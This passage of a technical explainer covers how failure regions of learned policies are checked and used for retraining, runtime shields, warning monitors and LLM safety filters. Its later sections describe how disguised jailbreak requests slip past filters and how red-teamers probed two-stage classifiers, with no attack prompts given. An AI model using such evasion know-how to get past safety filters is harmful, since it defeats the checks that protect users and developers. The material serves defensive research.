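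People should re-judge a random sample of both the reported failures and the reported passes from the region, without seeing the oracle's verdicts. Suppose the oracle reports that 90% of the tests fail, and people confirm 70% of the reported failures but find failures in 10% of the reported passes. The corrected precision is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 64%. If the false verdicts have something in common, they form a region too, and describing it helps whoever maintains the oracle.

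### Where the search looked

The rule "d at least 70" could also have come from the search. If the simulator only placed obstacles at 70 m or further, then every crash fits the rule, but so does every pass. The tester can detect this by comparing how common a feature is among the failures with how common it is among all the tests. Here it is 100% in both, so the feature is no evidence of what causes the crashes. Again, the tester can only make this comparison if they have kept the passes.

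To find failures that the comparison can't reveal because the first search missed them, the tester needs a second search that starts elsewhere or uses a different method. If the second search finds 40 failures and 28 are inside the region, the region covers 70% of them, and the other 12 may show how to widen the description. If those 12 include crashes at 45 m and 21 m/s, for example, the tester can drop the condition on distance.

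The second search may also find that the policy mostly behaves safely inside the region. This happens easily with language models, because if one model writes every test prompt, the prompts may share a tone or layout that the description doesn't mention, and the failures may depend on it. If the tested model rarely fails on ordinary prompts that fit the description, the missing condition is probably in the style of the first set, and the tester can look for it by rewriting some of the failing prompts in plainer words.

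## Using regions to retrain, block and monitor

Once a region has passed these checks, developers can train the policy on situations from it, warn an operator when the policy enters it, or refuse requests that fall inside it. The rule for including a cell gives each use a different threshold. The table assumes that the penalty for a missed failure is 1,000 times the penalty for a wasted test, and the other penalties are rough guesses.

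| Use of the region | What a false inclusion costs | Assumed cost | Include cells where more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| extra testing | a wasted run | 1 | 0.1% fail |
| a second, slower check | some computing time | 2 | 0.2% fail |
| retraining | a wasted training sample | 5 | 0.5% fail |
| refusing a request | a user gets no answer | 100 | 9% fail |
| shutting the system down | everyone loses the service | 1,000 | 50% fail |

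Different guesses would change the thresholds, but a region used for extra testing or quick second checks can nearly always be much wider than one used for refusals or shutdowns.

### Retraining

The more precise a region is, the more of the training samples drawn from it are failures. If the braking car's engineers collect training samples uniformly, 12% of them will be avoidable crashes. If they collect them from "d at least 40, v above 20", 61% will be, which gives them five times as many useful samples for the same budget. Most of the other 39% will be of little use for training.

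In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) used groups of similar failures to choose training data for a simulated robot that navigates offices by camera. One model explained each recorded collision, and another sorted the explanations into groups such as thin protruding objects, featureless walls and misjudged narrow gaps. The researchers then collected training samples in parts of the building with these features and trained the policy on a set that included 40,000 of these samples. The share of runs that failed fell from 46% to 18%, compared with 34% when the same number of samples was collected uniformly.

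More data alone therefore accounts for 12 of the 28 percentage points. The other 16 are good evidence that the descriptions identified places where the policy would have failed again. But this is one comparison on one robot, and Gupta and colleagues describe the gain as being in conditions that used to cause failures, so the improvement across all offices may be smaller.

Some of the explanations were probably wrong. On a separate set of kitchen-robot failures, the explaining model agreed with experts 76% of the time in simulation and 57% of the time on real robots. Retraining can still work despite such errors, because a sample from a harmless stretch of corridor still shows the robot how to drive along it. The same errors would do much more harm in a filter, which would stop the robot in that corridor unnecessarily.

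### Repairing one counterexample at a time

Earlier methods trained on the failing runs themselves. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta, in *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization* (2021), searched for failures by fitting a fast model of how close each run came to breaking a rule and using it to choose the next test. They then trained a second policy to act safely from the moments just before each failure, and made small updates to move the original policy towards the second one only in those situations.

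The second policy, which had trained only on failing runs, was also tested alone. The table shows how many failures a search of 200 tests found.

| Task | Original policy | Trained only on failures | Original policy after small updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| balancing a pole on a cart | 174 | 52 | 0 |
| swinging up a pendulum | 80 | 102 | 89 |
| walking on two legs | 41 | 145 | 0 |
| landing a spacecraft | 41 | 18 | 0 |

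In two of the four tasks, training only on failures produced a policy that failed more often than the original. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta explain that the new policy hadn't kept the original's good behaviour elsewhere. The small updates worked much better. The paper's text reports no remaining failures for any task, but its table lists 89 for the pendulum. The zeros come from the same kind of search that supplied the training failures, so failures that this search rarely finds may remain.

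*Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (Boetius and Leue, 2024) describes the general loop for repairing a policy. A program searches for failures, changes the policy until it no longer fails in any of the recorded cases, and searches again. If the search always finds a failure when one exists, the policy is safe once the loop ends, but the loop may never end.

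Checking a change by simulation is slow, so Boetius and Leue propose training a *safety critic*, a network that predicts how close a run from each state will come to being unsafe. The critic can also be wrong, so the loop repairs it alongside the policy. If the critic is trained only on the current policy's failures, it may stop recognising earlier ones, and the policy can return to its original behaviour undetected. This cycle could repeat forever, so they keep the old unsafe runs in the critic's training data. They do not test the method.

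Later experiments, with the office robot and with the robot arm of Clement and colleagues, give better evidence for training on whole regions.

### Why a repair makes the region out of date

A region describes the failures of one version of a policy. The repair that moved the car's braking point from 40 m to 65 m lets the car stop in time from any speed up to about 25.5 m/s, so only 28% of the starts in the old region of avoidable crashes still end in a crash. An emergency stop triggered by the old region would be unnecessary nearly three times out of four.

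Retraining can also cause new failures outside the old region. If the engineers retrain the network only on fast starts, it might learn to brake earlier at high speeds but wait until 5 m to brake at low speeds. A car at 10 m/s needs 10 m to stop, so it would crash, although no slow start from 40 m or further failed before retraining. A tester who searched only the old region after the repair would report a large improvement and miss the new crashes.

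The tester therefore has to search the whole space again after each repair and build a new region from the failures found. The old failures are still useful as tests, since a later repair may bring them back.

### Keeping a learner away from danger

A policy that learns by trial and error can cause harm during training. *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* (Ji and Filieri, 2023) uses regions to reduce this harm. The learner starts with no knowledge of its surroundings and discovers unsafe states by entering them. The method draws boxes that must contain every unsafe state found so far. The boxes may also contain some of the safe states the learner has visited, up to 5% in three of the four tasks and 15% in the other.

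When unsafe runs become too frequent, the learner stops exploring. A program then uses the boxes and the recorded steps between them to find small sets of situations and actions that lead to an unsafe state more often than allowed. The learner practises in simulations of these, with a penalty for each unsafe ending, and then returns to the real task. The table compares the average results of this method and standard learning methods over ten runs.

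| Task | Safe runs, standard | Safe runs, with practice | Reward, standard | Reward, with practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grid | 30% | 57% | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| slippery frozen lake | 34% | 44% | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| grid with continuous positions | 55% | 69% | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Mars rover | 68% | 78% | 0.95 | 0.86 |

The table's figures show that violations fell by about 29%, and that the average fall of 40.3% reported in the paper's abstract is actually the average relative rise in the share of safe runs. The reduction is useful, but even with practice, between 22% and 56% of the runs were unsafe, so the method doesn't make it acceptable to learn on a real vehicle.

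Calling safe states unsafe makes the learner avoid them. Suppose a rover's shortest route runs through a gap between two craters. If one box covers both craters, it also covers the gap, and the rover learns to take a longer route. The reward fell only in the rover task, by 9%. That task also had the loosest limit on false inclusions, and its unsafe areas have shapes that boxes can't match exactly. The wide boxes may have caused part of the loss, though Ji and Filieri suggest that safer exploration is also more cautious and slower to find the best route.

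A strict ban could also make a wrong label permanent, because a rover that never enters the gap can't learn that the gap is safe. Ji and Filieri avoid this by lowering the estimated value of risky actions instead of forbidding them, so the learner still tries them occasionally. They also discard a simulated run if the records contain no real step that matches it, which can happen when a box wrongly counts safe states as unsafe.

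### Shields

A *runtime shield* is a small program that checks each of a policy's commands and replaces those it considers unsafe. Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, build shields from a simple controller and a threshold. For a small drone with tilt η and turning rate ω, the controller's command is

k = −0.48η − 1.29ω

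The shield lets the network's command through if it is within 0.59 of k, and otherwise sends k. At η = 0.2 and ω = 0.1, k is about −0.23, so the shield passes a command of 0.3 and replaces a command of 0.5. The region it blocks is therefore the set of commands far from what the simple controller would do. Some of those commands are safe, and the threshold determines how many of the safe ones are blocked.

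To set the threshold, a program runs the system with different values and minimises

log(V + 1) − N / (I + 1)

where V is the number of violations, I the number of interventions and N the number of interventions that prevented a violation. This formula puts a price on the two errors. With natural logarithms, a first violation adds 0.69, while making every intervention necessary can subtract at most 1. The program would therefore accept one violation in exchange for a very large drop in needless interventions, but never two.

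On eight simulated systems, including drones, pendulums and cars, an average of 7.9% of runs were unsafe without a shield. With the new shield, all 1,000 runs on each system were safe. An older type of shield was equally safe but intervened 473 times per 1,000 runs, compared with 313 for the new one.

When Shi and colleagues chose the threshold at random, 11.7% of runs were unsafe, more than with no shield. Each intervention puts the system on a new path, which can lead to dangers the network would never have met on its own.

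Even the well-chosen shields made the systems slower to settle into a steady state. The systems took 13.3 steps on average with the network alone, 23.6 with the shielded network and 25.1 with the simple controllers, so shielding removed most of the networks' speed advantage over the simple controllers. The method also assumes that linear equations describe the system's motion well enough and that the safe states form a single region without dents or holes. A drone that must stay below a certain tilt meets the second condition, but a robot that must drive around a table doesn't.

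### Warnings

False alarms are more acceptable in a warning system than in a shield, provided that a person or a second program decides how to respond to each warning. Gupta and colleagues gave the descriptions of their failure groups to a model for predicting failures from videos. They measured its performance with the *F1 score*, which combines precision and coverage and weights false alarms and missed failures equally.

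| Test | F1 without descriptions | F1 with descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| car crashes, same collection | 54.1 | 71.4 |
| car crashes, another collection | 69.6 | 77.9 |
| office robot, same building | 67.4 | 77.2 |
| office robot, another building | 40.5 | 50.0 |

The second and fourth rows test whether the descriptions help with failures from places that weren't used to write them. The descriptions improved scores there by 8 to 10 points. A conventional detector trained on labelled collisions scored 78.8 in the familiar building but only 22.4 in the other one, so descriptions in words seem to transfer better than the detector's learned patterns. At a score of 50.0, though, the monitor still makes two mistakes for every failure it correctly predicts.

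For cars, the warnings came 0.61 seconds before the event on average. At 25 m/s a car covers about 15 m in that time, and if it brakes at 5 m/s² it will still be moving at about 22 m/s after those 15 m, so the warning is more useful for tightening seat belts than for avoiding the crash. Indoors, where robots move slowly, a warning of 1.21 seconds can be enough. In one example, the monitor recognised a glass door that the robot was about to drive into, and a backup planner steered the robot away.

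### Blocking attacks after one example

Developers of language models often use a *filter*, a separate program that rejects harmful requests before they reach the model. Attackers disguise requests to get past it. In *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), Yang, Fu and colleagues tested a widely used filter on 100 harmful requests. It caught 72% of them in plain wording, but only 50%, 20% and 12% when the researchers disguised them in three different ways, none of which appeared in the filter's training data.

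Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, studied whether a developer can block a whole type of attack after seeing it once. They took one successful example of each of six attack types and had a language model write up to 1,000 variants of each example, keeping its style but asking for different harmful things. They then trained a filter on the variants together with ordinary requests.

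Averaged over three protected models, the filter cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold for new attacks of the same types, and more than 15-fold for versions that the researchers had altered as an attacker might after being blocked. The filter had seen no examples of these altered versions, so this is direct evidence that acting on a widened region can stop unseen failures.

The improvement came from widening the examples. When the filter trained on repeated copies of the single examples, about 12% of attacks across both test sets succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when it trained on 1,000 variants per type. Filters that described the attack types with text patterns worked well on new attacks of the same types, but they lost much more of their effectiveness on the altered versions than the trained filter did.

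The trained filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. This test was rather easy, because its harmless requests came from the same collection as those in the training data, and the collection's makers had removed inappropriate content. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the filter treats harmless questions on sensitive subjects, which a filter is most likely to refuse by mistake.

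Peng and colleagues also point out that the approach suits attacks whose individual successes do little damage, because someone has to notice the first success before the developer can generalize from it. That is too late if one answer could cause a catastrophe. An attacker who knows how the developer makes variants may also look for changes that the variants don't include.

### Filters that keep learning

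Later systems repeat this process as new attacks appear. Yang and colleagues flag requests that look unlike the filter's training data, then update the filter on them. The filter reached its best performance against a new attack after a median of two updates, and its F1 score on familiar requests was still 85% at the end. However, this method can flag unusual requests that are harmless and miss harmful ones that look ordinary.

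*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that the security company Sangfor updates in this way for its customers. Staff confirm each new threat and supply at least 30 examples, from which language models write about 4,000 training samples. Half of these are harmless, and many are deliberately close to the boundary. If the threat is advice on illegal gambling, for example, the harmless half includes questions about avoiding gambling, because the filter could otherwise learn to refuse the whole subject.

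The system also checks which way the current filter errs on the new threat and adjusts the training set to correct that error. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. Over two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without people taking over. This is good evidence from real use, although the company set its own standard for success.

To find harmful subjects that nobody has named yet, the system looks for clusters of at least 30 unusual conversations and sends them to staff. A very wide region is sensible here because staff discard the harmless clusters. The system recalculates what counts as unusual after each update, for the same reason a repaired car needs a new region.

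*Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) tested whether learning new attacks makes a defence worse at stopping old ones. Training the defence on new attack methods cut their success rate against one model from 12.5% to 2.3%. A version that worked as a filter stopped all of the new attacks and was no worse at stopping the earlier ones.

### One attack in 10,000 requests

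Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and a filter catches 95% of attacks but also flags 0.5% of harmless requests. A million requests then contain 100 attacks, of which the filter catches 95. It also flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless requests. The precision of its alarms is

95 / (95 + 5,000) = 1.9%

More than 98 of every 100 people it refuses have done nothing wrong. Catching all 100 attacks would raise the precision only to 2.0%. Only a lower rate of false alarms makes a real difference:

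| Harmless requests flagged | False alarms per million requests | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 16% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |

*DARWIN* (2026) trains a filter against attacks that keep changing. It reports that the filter catches 95.0% of unsafe requests on average and passes "nearly 100%" of harmless ones on standard tests. All three rows of the table would fit that description. Tests with a few thousand harmless requests can't reliably distinguish the last two rows, because the filter would flag only one or two of those requests in either case.

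The filter can still be useful despite its low precision. If an alarm leads to a second check, 5,095 checks per million requests may be acceptable for finding 95 attacks. But if an alarm closes the user's account, thousands of innocent customers would lose their accounts.

### A cheap check before a refusal

Suppose the 5,095 alarms go to a slower filter that also catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. About 90 attacks and 50 harmless requests remain, so precision rises from 1.9% to 64%, while coverage falls only from 95% to 90%. But the harmless requests that the first filter wrongly flagged are likely to be hard for the second one too. If it wrongly flags 20% of them, about 1,000 remain and precision is only 8%. The second filter therefore needs to make different mistakes from the first.

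Anthropic, for example, uses filters to block requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and required 23.7% more computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues write in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that the added refusals and computation limited its use.

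The new system has two stages. The first applies a simple formula to the protected model's internal activations, which takes almost no extra computing. The second is a separate language model, whose score the system averages with the first stage's score. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the first stage sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second, and the system refused only 0.05% of the traffic. Refusing everything the first stage flagged would have produced 110 times as many refusals. The two stages also agreed less with each other than two separate language models did, which helps explain why combining the stages worked.

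The drop from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates the second stage's contribution, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of real traffic. The larger gain was in compute, which fell to 3.5% of what that version used. The 0.05% also includes correct refusals. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, at most a fifth of the refusals could be correct.

The first stage has to flag broadly because anything it passes is not checked again. Testers spent about 1,700 hours making 198,000 attempts to break the whole system. They found one serious weakness, and no single method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. At the older design's rate, they would have found 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none, so this test alone is weak evidence that the new system is harder to break. Paid testers also found no method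 that worked on all eight questions against an intermediate two-stage version, but experts outside that programme later found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort.
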